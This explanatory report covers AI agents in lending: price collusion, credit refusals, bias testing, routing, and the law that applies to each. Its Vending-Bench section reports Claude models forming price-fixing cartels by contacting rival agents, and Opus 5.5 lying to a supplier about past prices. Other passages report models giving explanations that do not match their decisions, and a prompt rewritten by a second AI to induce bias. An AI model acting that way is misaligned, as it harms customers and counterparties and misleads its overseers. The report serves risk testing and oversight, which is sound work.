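The gain averaged about 85% in their main experiment, which is equivalent to each firm in the table earning $320. When the economists forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to the old price over several periods. The gain fell to 64% with three programs and 56% with four.

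Critics doubted that any company would use such a program, because it needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn and competitors could exploit it. At one price change a day, half a million periods would take almost 1,400 years.

The main evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption when a station suddenly began changing prices more often and responding to rivals faster. Stations with no local competitor earned no more after adopting the software. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it, by 28% in the 2020 version of the study. The increase took about a year to appear, which fits the idea that the software was learning, but the economists could not see how it set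 prices.

### Language models that avoid price wars

Language models remove much of the practical objection, because a company can use one without a long training period. In the main experiment by Fish and colleagues, two agents running on GPT-4 competed for 300 periods. In each period, an agent received its costs, the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention cooperation or that its rival was also software.

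The researchers ran the experiment 42 times with two versions of the instructions, neither of which would look suspicious to a lawyer. One version repeated the importance of profit, and the other pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both versions. They were substantially higher with the first, and combined profits came close to those of a monopoly.

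To find out why, the researchers rewound the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised prices by about 39 cents on the scale used in the table, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. Concern about a price war was therefore at least part of the cause. Agents running GPT-5.2, a much newer model, also set high prices.

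This experiment used a simple market in which demand followed one formula, and later work suggests that the effect depends heavily on the number and type of competitors. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two agents instructed to value future profits settled about 22% above the competitive price. Three agents reached 36%, though more slowly, while four reached 11% and five reached 3%. When a language model competed with a Q-learning program, they did not reach lasting collusion in 1,000 periods because the program could not interpret the model's cooperative pricing signals.

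On this evidence, an agent that sells personal loans against 30 other lenders is unlikely to sustain high prices by itself. The risk is greater for a company with one or two real competitors, such as a rural petrol station.

In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell and divided up the market, each specialising in different products. A company that monitored only its prices might miss this. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) covers research showing that even simple algorithms can raise prices. In some of this theoretical work, prices rise without either side threatening or punishing the other, so a test that looks only for punishment can also miss high prices.

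### Agents that form cartels by email

The agents in these experiments could communicate only through their prices. Andon Labs, which helped run Anthropic's shop, also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench, which gives a model $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make money. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can contact each other.

Several versions of Claude used their contact with competing agents to fix prices in business simulations. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, though less than earlier models. In other business simulations, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. It recognised that price-fixing could break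 American competition law but later suggested price floors and splitting up the products, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also broke 11 truces.

By contrast, its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The other two models did not collude either, and GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games, so a model can earn good profits without colluding.

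All three still deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 once took the prices it had really paid, reduced each by about a fifth, and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. A human buyer who did this could expose the company to a claim for misrepresentation.

These are simulations, and there were too few runs to estimate a reliable rate of misconduct. But they show how much a model's behaviour can change between versions. A lender that tested its pricing agent on Opus 4.8 and then let the supplier move it to Opus 5 could have replaced an agent that sometimes joined cartels with one that tried to join one in every run.

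### Why the law looks for an agreement

In Britain and America, competition law mainly prohibits agreements between rivals, and a high price alone is not usually illegal. A petrol station may legally raise its price because the station across the road has done so. A judge can order two companies to stop discussing prices, but it is hard to see how a judge could order one to ignore a rival's posted price. British law also prohibits looser forms of coordination, called concerted practices, but these still require some kind of contact.

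If the lender's agent and its rivals' agents keep rates at 14% only by watching each other's advertised prices, there may therefore be no violation, even if borrowers pay as much as they would to a cartel. Many economists and lawyers consider this a gap in the law. Closing it is difficult because a rule against following rivals' prices would also prohibit much ordinary competition.

Using software does not protect companies that agree to fix prices. In 2016 Britain's competition authority fined Trod, an online seller of posters, £163,371 for agreeing with a competitor that they would not undercut each other on Amazon. The two companies used repricing software to carry out the agreement.

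Cartels like those in Vending-Bench, where agents make the agreement and no person knows about it, are harder to classify, and no court appears to have ruled on one. A company would probably struggle to disown an email in which its agent offered to fix a price, much as Air Canada could not disown its chatbot, but a criminal case would normally also require proof of intent. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department told a 2026 conference that "'The model did it' is not compliance," according to Fish and colleagues. If directors know about such emails and leave the agent running, they are choosing to tolerate law-breaking rather than taking a business risk.

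### RealPage and the shared supplier

Rivals can also coordinate through a shared supplier. RealPage sells American landlords software that recommends rents. In August 2024 the Justice Department sued the company, alleging that it used confidential data from competing landlords to align their rents.

The Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). According to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), RealPage's software may not use competitors' private information to calculate rents, and RealPage may not train the underlying models on data from active leases. It may still train them on older data.

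The company must also stop collecting private information through market surveys, and remove or redesign features that discourage rent cuts or align competitors' prices. ProPublica reports that a court-appointed monitor will check compliance. Cases against landlords have continued separately. One landlord, LivCor, received its own final consent judgment by July 2026, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026).

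The settlement in the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) was reached without a trial or an admission. It is not a precedent, because no court decided whether RealPage's software was illegal. In *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, the law firm Taft tells landlords that they can mostly carry on as usual. That may be true for a landlord whose supplier has already changed its software, but it is risky advice for a company in another industry that has never asked what its supplier does with clients' data.

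Competitors do not break the law merely by sharing a supplier of pricing software. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same software. The claimants did not allege that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data, and each hotel could ignore the software's recommendations.

California has gone further with AB 325, in force since January 2026. The law covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The data need not be private. Using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade is illegal, and so is coercing someone to adopt the price it recommends. The law also makes claims easier to start, because a claimant no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. An agent that one lender built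 for itself would fall outside the definition. If 50 lenders bought the same agent and it used their rivals' advertised rates, the agent could be covered, but a claimant would still have to show an agreement or coercion.

### Personal prices

A pricing agent can also charge different customers different prices for the same thing. Lenders have always done this to some extent, because a borrower who is more likely to default costs more to serve. An agent can go further and estimate how much each person is willing to pay.

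In December 2025 Consumer Reports and two campaign groups published a test of Instacart, an American grocery delivery service. More than 400 volunteers put the same products in their baskets at the same time. About three-quarters of the products appeared at more than one price, and the highest price was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart said the differences came from random experiments by retailers that did not use shoppers' personal data. It ended the experiments about two weeks later.

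If that explanation was right, nobody was charging shoppers more because of who they were. Many people objected anyway, and they had no way to tell a random price from a personal one. A company that runs random price tests should expect the same suspicion. The results of these tests also give an agent the data it needs to learn which customers will pay more.

Under New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, a business that uses a customer's personal data to set a price must display this notice next to the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The notice doesn't show whether the customer is paying more or less than other people. A purely random price needs no notice. The law took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge dismissed a challenge from a retailers' association, and each violation can cost up to $1,000. The law exempts insurers and many financial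 institutions, so it would probably not apply to the lender's loans even if the lender operated in New York.

Personalized prices can help most customers and still leave customers as a group worse off. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested them at ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website whose customers are employers, in a study published in 2023. Compared with the best single price, personalized prices raised the company's expected profits by 19%. More than 60% of customers benefited, but their gains were smaller than the other customers' losses.

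Mills sees the same conflict in retail finance, where personalisation could match products to people's needs but could also allow opaque pricing, manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable customers. It is hard for a board to tell useful personalisation from extraction (charging people more because they are unlikely to go elsewhere), since the same data can serve either purpose. An agent could learn from the self-employed plumber's bank statements that repayments should vary with the season, or that the plumber needs a van by Monday and won't have time to compare lenders.

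For years, British insurers raised prices for customers who renewed without shopping around. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority banned this practice in home and motor insurance in January 2022, and insurers must now offer renewing customers a price no higher than they would offer an equivalent new customer. Personal loans have no equivalent rule, but lenders must still be able to show that their products give fair value.

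### Floors, ceilings and barred inputs

The lender can prevent many loss-making quotes by having separate software calculate a minimum interest rate, or floor, for each applicant. If funding costs 4%, administration costs 2% and expected losses are 3%, the floor is 9%. A customer who talks the agent down to 7% still gets a quote of at least 9%, unless a person approves an exception. On £10,000 outstanding for a year, the difference is £200. The floor has to use current costs, because the loss from an outdated floor grows with every quote until somebody corrects it.

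A ceiling can limit the damage from collusion only if the lender bases it on its own costs. Suppose the lender caps its rates at one point above the market average. If rivals' agents push the average from 12% to 15%, the ceiling rises from 13% to 16%, and the lender's agent can match the increase. A ceiling set five points above the lender's cost-based floor would stay at 14%.

The lender should also decide what information its agent may not use. Given the RealPage settlement, it could ask a supplier whether the agent receives competitors' private data when it sets a price, and whether anyone trained the model on such data. The agent should have no way to send messages to rivals, and the lender should log and review what the agent writes to everyone else. When the agent sets personal prices, the lender might bar it from using the time of night, the type of phone and any signs of distress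 in a customer's messages. These limits do not prevent collusion through advertised prices, since the agents in the main experiments saw nothing more confidential than each other's prices.

### Testing the agent against rivals

A company can't find out whether its agent will collude just by asking the agent. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and it said no. Searching the agent's notes for suspicious words is not much better. The agents in their study kept prices high throughout, but only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

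The lender could instead test the agent before launch in a simulated market, where it would compete against a copy of itself, agents running on other models, and a simple program that always undercuts. The lender would run each match at least 20 times, because results vary, and calculate the profit gain. It would also force a rival to cut its price once and watch how the agent responds. An agent that matches the cut and then returns to the old high price is behaving as Calvano and colleagues' programs did. The lender should repeat the test whenever it edits the agent's instructions, because a few harmless-looking words can change prices substantially.

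The results depend on how well the simulation represents real customers, and no regulator has said how large a profit gain is too large. An agent that has learned not to compete earns more than one that competes, so it looks better in the pricing team's monthly figures. Someone whose bonus does not depend on margins should therefore run these tests and report the results.

### Comparing customers fairly

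To find unfair personalized prices, the lender has to compare what it earns from different groups, because rates alone can mislead. In this example, costs other than losses are 6% for everyone.

| Customers | Expected losses | Average rate | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employed, applied during the day | 3% | 12% | 3 points |
| Self-employed, applied during the day | 5% | 14% | 3 points |
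| Employed, applied after midnight | 3% | 15% | 6 points |

The self-employed pay more than employed people who apply during the day, but the lender earns the same margin from both. Employed people who apply after midnight pay three points more than other employed customers, though they are no riskier. Perhaps the agent has learned to charge them more because they are worried and will accept almost any rate. The lender should find out why they pay more, and should stop charging the difference unless it finds a cost it had overlooked.

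The comparison depends on accurate loss estimates. If the lender's software misreads self-employed people's income, and their actual losses are 3% rather than the estimated 5%, the lender is earning five percentage points from them after losses, and the table doesn't show it. Repayment records would eventually reveal the mistake, but only for people who accepted the loan.

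## Agents that grant or refuse credit

Unlike a customer who gets a high quote, a refused applicant has no rate to compare with other lenders' and usually knows only the reason the lender gives. American and European law therefore regulate the explanation as well as the decision.

### A refusal, step by step

Suppose the self-employed plumber applies for a £12,000 loan over four years. The credit agent pulls a credit file and asks for six months of bank statements. As before, it overlooks irregular payments and records a monthly income of £2,100 instead of £3,000. It subtracts £1,500 for living costs and £250 for existing debts, which leaves £350. At 14% interest the loan would cost about £328 a month, so the plumber would have £22 to spare. The lender requires at least £100, so the agent refuses and writes that the plumber's income is too low.

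If the agent had used the right income, the plumber would have had £922 to spare, and the agent would have gone on to set the loan's amount, rate and length. The agent did the arithmetic correctly but misread the statements.

*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models answer questions about bank statements and mortgage applications. Its 188 test cases use invented documents and questions adapted from ones that users had asked a working loan chatbot. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.8% on a measure that gives partial credit for incomplete lists. Newer models would probably score higher. A mortgage software vendor partly funded the work.

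The pattern of Gemini's errors should worry a lender more than its score. The researchers asked each question twice, with different documents. Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong after a wrong answer to the first as after a correct one. Most of its errors therefore came from a consistent misunderstanding, like the agent's treatment of irregular income, so running the same application again would not reveal them.

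Toles and colleagues also added deposits from named people and asked seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin. The models' answers included deposits from people with English names 15.7% of the time and deposits from people with non-English names 74.0% of the time. If a lender made extra checks on deposits flagged as foreign, some applicants would wait longer and send more documents because of who had paid them, even if the lender approved them just as often. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) proposes auditing for this. It simulates a loan decision by several agents and looks for differences in scoring and scrutiny as well as in approvals.

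### Reasons a lender can calculate

A conventional credit score adds up points for a fixed list of inputs. Suppose the hypothetical American lender used one with a pass mark of 200, and an applicant scored 185.

| Input | Applicant's points | Average for people who only just passed | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Record of paying on time | 80 | 75 | +5 |
| Length of credit history | 50 | 42 | +8 |
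| Time at current address | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| Share of card limits in use | 35 | 55 | −20 |
| Total | 185 | 202 | −17 |

The main reasons for refusal are card use and time at the address, the two inputs on which the applicant fell furthest behind. American regulators accept this method, and anyone with the table can repeat the calculation.

Many lenders now use machine-learning models, and they often explain the predictions with SHAP, a method that estimates how far each input pushed a prediction up or down. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a growing body of work that uses a language model to turn those estimates into prose, and warns that fluent text can make a wrong reason more persuasive than the right one. But the lender can at least check the prose against the estimates.

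A credit agent that reads letters and bank statements has no fixed list of inputs from which the lender could calculate the reasons for a decision, and the agent's own explanation may be wrong.

### What American lenders must tell applicants

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to notify an applicant of a refusal, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or didn't score enough points. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered.

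The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, published circulars in 2022 and 2023 warning that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit even when they use complex algorithms. That duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

The regulation's sample form lists "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" as a reason for refusal. That would accurately describe why the agent refused the plumber, but the plumber could not tell from it that the agent had the wrong income. The rules don't require lenders to state the figure they used, but doing so would cost them almost nothing and would let applicants find this kind of mistake themselves.

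### When the stated reason is not the real one

A language model can give the wrong reason for a decision even when its prompt contains the right one. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested models by giving them SHAP estimates, which show how each input affected a prediction, for decisions about loans, jobs and students, and asking them to write explanations. In 86% of the cases where a model got the direction of an input's effect wrong, it presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the bad outcome. In one German credit dataset, for instance, having no checking account counted in applicants' favour, although it sounds like a weakness. When nothing in the prompt seemed to justify a refusal, models sometimes invented a reason. More expensive models made fewer mistakes.

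If the language model made the decision itself, there are no estimates to compare with its explanation. Researchers can still change the facts and see whether the model behaves as its explanation implies. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations generally help to predict what they will do, but that some are badly misleading. In one scenario, doing nothing would kill four men and acting would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to do nothing, and explained that it avoided active steps when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to act.

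The lender can test the reason an agent gives for refusing credit. If the agent says an applicant's income is too low, the lender can raise the income in a copy of the file and run the agent on that copy several times. If the agent still refuses, income was not the whole reason.

An explanation can also be true but useless. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family who apply for American public housing with savings above the limit and a suitable home of their own, either of which disqualifies them. A model listed only the savings as a reason. If the family reduced their savings and applied again, the housing agency would refuse them because of the home.

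The study tested 20 models on rules for public benefits and computer access. It did not cover credit decisions, but a lender's rules can overlap in the same way. When several rules could each justify a refusal, 37% of the explanations that fully described one correct reason left out another, so a person who fixed the stated problem would still have been refused. The leading commercial models named enough reasons for the person to avoid another refusal in 92% to 99% of such cases, and weaker models did better when asked for every applicable rule.

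American law requires a lender to give its principal reasons for refusing credit, but not to explain how the applicant could get approved. Arunkumar V recommends taking the reasons from the decision rules themselves, which would help with both. The lender's separate software that checks each proposal could list every lending rule the applicant failed, and the language model would only put the list into plain English. This would not explain why the agent recorded an income of £2,100, so the lender would still need to log which deposits the agent counted.

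### Discrimination that nobody intended

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age or income from public benefits. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that harms one group much more than others without a good enough business reason. Disparate impact is especially relevant to AI because it can be proved without showing that anyone meant to discriminate.

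Regulation B had recognised disparate impact, as the "effects test", since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the 2026 change to the regulation. In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The CFPB proposed a new rule that November and received about 64,500 comments, mostly opposed. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the agency adopted the rule as proposed. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

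The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for the effects test. Under the revised rule, neutral criteria are prohibited only if someone designed or applied them as proxies "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people with a protected characteristic, according to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts lending programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups. It does not change the duty to give reasons.

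An agent that marks applicants down because part of their income comes from public benefits still breaks federal law, because it uses a protected characteristic directly. But under the CFPB's new reading, an agent can lawfully favour people whose wages arrive on the same day each month, even if this lowers approvals for one ethnic group, as long as nobody intended that effect.

The concept of intention is hard to apply to an agent, because the agent may have found a pattern that no one at the lender chose. Knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it, but if directors saw figures showing the effect and kept the agent running unchanged, a claimant could more easily argue that they wanted the result.

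The CFPB's rule may not survive court challenges. Two non-profit groups and two companies that provide bias-testing services challenged it in Washington in May 2026. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group filed a second case in Boston on 29 October. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*).

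KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the CFPB's new rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, or state laws on disparate impact. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. A lender that operates nationally would therefore be unwise to stop testing for disparate impact.

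### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over its use of AI underwriting models. The models were not agents, but an agent could easily repeat most of the alleged faults.

One lender's model used the average default rate at the college an applicant had attended. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or to get worse terms. The input does not refer to race and probably helps predict default, but it penalises applicants for defaults by other people who attended the same college.

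Earnest also had a "knockout rule" that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. Even a simple fixed rule like this can be unlawful. The state further alleged that Earnest trained its models on arbitrary human decisions, sent applicants inaccurate reasons for refusal, and did not test its models for disparate impact.

Earnest agreed to drop the college default rate and the knockout rule, write policies for its use of AI, set up a detailed governance structure and report regularly to the state. Because it settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true. But the state treated the lack of testing as a failing in itself, so a board can't assume that it is safer not to know what testing would show.

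### The adverse impact ratio

A common first test for disparate impact compares approval rates:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the group in question ÷ approval rate of the most successful group

If the lender approves 45% of applicants from one group and 60% from another, the ratio of the approval rates is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75. This is below the "four-fifths" guideline of 0.8, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 to decide which hiring practices deserved a closer look. The guideline is not a legal test for lending, and a ratio above or below 0.8 doesn't prove whether a lender discriminated.

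The ratio can mislead in small samples. If only 20 people from the first group apply, a 45% approval rate means nine approvals, compared with 12 at the other group's rate. Chance alone would produce nine or fewer about 13% of the time, but it could not plausibly explain the same gap in rates with 2,000 applicants.

The ratio of approval rates is also of little use when a lender approves almost everyone. If a lender approves 80% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio is 0.84, which meets the guideline, but the lender refuses the first group four times as often (20% against 5%). A board should therefore see refusal rates too.

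A low ratio may reflect real differences in income or debts, so the lender next has to find out which inputs cause the gap and whether it needs them. If removing one input raises the lower approval rate from 45% to 50% while the other stays at 60%, the ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.83. If borrowers then default no more often than before, the lender would struggle to justify putting the input back.

To calculate any of this, the lender has to know which group each applicant belongs to. American lenders generally can't ask about race except on mortgage applications, so they often estimate it from surnames and addresses. In the EU, companies that supply or use AI systems may now process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The lender should give this information to the people who run the test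 but not to the agent.

### Experiments on language models

A lender can test the agent for racial bias before launch, when there are no real decisions to compare, by giving it the same application twice and changing only the applicant's race or a name that suggests it.

The first paper to report an experiment of this kind in lending began circulating in 2024, and its current version is *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers made six copies of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications, pairing each race label (Black or white) with each of three credit scores. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approving Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than identical white applicants, and charging them interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Labelling an applicant Black reduced approvals as much as lowering the credit score by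 120 points, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 52. The researchers found similar patterns in eight models from three companies, and when they signalled race only through names or cities.

Adding a sentence that told the model to use no bias eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points.

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, doubted that an instruction solves the problem of bias, because it might only hide the bias. They instead adjusted the internal workings of five openly available models from 2024, which cut the racial gap in loan terms by a third on average. In their simplest test, one model quoted higher interest rates to Black men with low credit scores than to white men with the same scores, but was more confident about approving the Black men.

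Studies from 2026 mostly find smaller differences, often in the other direction. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 12 invented loan applicants, each presented under names suggesting six combinations of race and sex. It found no significant differences in lending, with adverse impact ratios from 0.85 to 1.00. Twelve profiles are too few to rule out a modest bias, and the models made single decisions instead of working through an application as an agent would.

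*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) covered 18 models. When they rated credit applicants, 16 favoured women and 14 favoured Black applicants, though the average effects were only a few points on a scale of 100. Claude Sonnet 5, however, rated Black applicants lower. A lender therefore can't tell from research on other models which groups its own agent favours. A bias in favour of women or Black applicants could still create a legal risk, since American law also protects men and white people.

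These studies used different designs, so they don't measure how much models have improved. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) compared asking a model to score applicants, to approve or refuse them, and to rank them. It found that how researchers set up a test can affect the result about as much as the applicant's race does. A lender whose agent approves and refuses loans should test it on approvals and refusals.

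Even careful researchers can mistake noise for bias. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues found that the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups was about 2.4 times the gap between two identical runs, and they took this for substantial disparity. But the range of six random numbers is on average about 2.25 times the gap between two, so nearly all of the apparent bias was an artefact. The expected range grows with the number of groups, so a lender that compares 20 customer groups could make a bigger mistake.

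An agent that passes a bias test may still make biased decisions if its prompt or internal workings are changed. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary draft by two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity, describes tests on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in names associated with Black or white people. The main model treated the two groups equally. However, the researchers could still measure a difference between the groups inside the model, and when they amplified that difference at certain points, nearly all the decisions they targeted reversed. They also had a second AI system rewrite the prompt until the model became biased against Black applicants, even though the prompt never openly asked for biased decisions.

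A lender's agent is unlikely to face this exact attack, but an ordinary change to its prompt or model might also bring out a bias. The lender should therefore repeat its paired tests when it tests for drift.

### European limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let applicants put their side of the case, contest the decision and get a person to intervene.

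In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off each decision. The case involved SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company, which had supplied a poor score to a lender that then refused someone a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, perhaps neither company would have had to explain the result, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

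The same reasoning could apply inside a single company. If underwriters accept nearly everything the credit agent recommends, a court could treat the recommendation as the real decision. Human reviewers often defer to machines, so the lender would need evidence that its underwriters sometimes disagree with the agent.

A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone operator in Austria that had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested that the customer could not afford it. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had applied to their data. Providing a complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different personal data would have changed the result might help. If a company claims that an explanation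 would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

For the plumber, such an explanation might be that the agent counted £2,100 of monthly income and that £2,178 would have been enough for approval. The lender can work this out because affordability is a calculation. It would be much harder for the lender to explain how the agent had weighed a letter from the plumber's accountant.

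Britain has since loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant decisions to be fully automated, with stricter conditions for sensitive data. Companies must still tell people about these decisions and let them ask for human intervention.

### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, apart from those that detect fraud. A supplier must manage the system's risks, document how it works and design it to record events automatically. A lender that uses the system must keep its logs and have it overseen by people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system's design must let those people understand its limits, override it and stop it. Suppliers must also help them stay aware of the tendency to trust the system too much, but awareness alone may not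 make them better at spotting its errors.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before then, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them for credit systems until 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new date is fixed whether or not technical standards are ready, so companies should not count on another delay.

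A system that enters service before the new date falls under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. In *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) reported that critics feared companies would rush risky systems to market to escape the rules, perhaps permanently.

The exemption for older systems may work less well for agents than for conventional scores. A bank can leave a scoring formula unchanged for years, but one of the supplier's updates to a credit agent's model could eventually count as a significant change, and the lender and supplier might disagree about which one. The GDPR has no such exemption, so European applicants can already use it to challenge an agent's refusal.

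## Agents that route customers

The hypothetical lender's routing agent makes 5,000 decisions a day about which customers reach a person or wait, which channel or offer they get, and which complaints go to someone senior. A lender has to tell refused applicants why they were refused, but it usually doesn't have to tell customers why they are kept waiting.

An agent that keeps sending people who have lost their jobs to a chatbot is in effect deciding who gets help with repayments, even though each decision looks too minor for a board. Sending a customer to a chatbot doesn't change their contract, and they can normally try again. Ten minutes in a queue is probably also too minor to fall under the European and British rules on automated decisions.

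A single bad routing can cost a customer money. An American tried to pay a credit card bill on the day it was due, but the bank's chatbot sent them back and forth between menus without ever offering to connect them to a person. The next day they had a late fee and a late payment on their credit history. HotNews.ro's *„Nu am cont. Cum să mă loghez?* retells the case from a CFPB report. Unlike the customer whom Air Canada's chatbot misinformed, this customer had no wrong answer to complain about.

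### How a routing agent chooses

Suppose the self-employed plumber now has a loan, loses a big client and types "Can I pay later this month?" into the lender's app. The agent reads the message together with the plumber's account, payment record and earlier contacts. It might estimate a 75% chance that the plumber simply wants to change the payment date and a 25% chance that the plumber is in real financial difficulty. It may also predict how profitable the plumber will be. It then chooses where to send the plumber, and the outcome influences later choices.

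In this case, the routing agent sends the plumber to the chatbot, which postpones the payment by two weeks, and the plumber misses the new date too. A specialist would have asked why the money was short.

Whether the agent learns from this depends on how the lender measures success. A common measure is containment, the share of conversations that end without involving a member of staff. By this measure, the plumber's conversation counts as a success, as does every conversation that an annoyed customer ended by closing the app.

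An agent that has to keep costs down compares destinations roughly like this:

expected cost = cost of the first contact + chance the customer comes back × cost of the next contact

Customers who give up don't come back, so the formula treats giving up as a saving.

Ranking callers by predicted value causes a different problem. Staff don't work any faster, so moving some callers up the queue makes others wait longer. If 1,000 callers wait six minutes on average, and the agent cuts the wait to one minute for the 300 most profitable, the other 700 wait about 8.1 minutes (assuming all calls take equally long). The overall average is still six minutes, so a board that sees only the average won't notice. The 700 are likely to include people who are behind with repayments and some people about whom the lender knows little. The consumer group Which? has warned the FCA about new forms of disadvantage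 caused by gaps in people's data.

The agent can also choose the wrong offer. If people who are short of money often accept a larger loan, an agent that pursues profit may send them to the sales team when they need lower repayments.

### Fewer complaints and less help

Suppose 200 of the lender's 5,000 daily customers are in financial difficulty. Before the lender had an agent, all 200 spoke to staff and 180 got help. The agent now sends 40 straight to the specialist team, which helps them all, and 160 to the chatbot. The chatbot helps 50 of the 160. Another 30 persist until they reach a person who can help, and the other 80 give up.

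| Customers in difficulty, per day | Before the agent | With the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Got help | 180 | 120 |
| Left without help | 20 | 80 |
| Share of those left without help who complained | 40% | 5% |
| Complaints | 8 | 4 |

Complaints have halved while the number of people left without help has quadrupled. The share who complain could easily fall this much, because staff on the phone can hear that a customer is unhappy and record it, but a customer who closes an app leaves no record of dissatisfaction. The agent may also route complaints. British rules treat most expressions of dissatisfaction as complaints, which the lender must record and normally answer within eight weeks. If the agent files "I've asked for help three times" as a general enquiry, the number of recorded complaints falls further.

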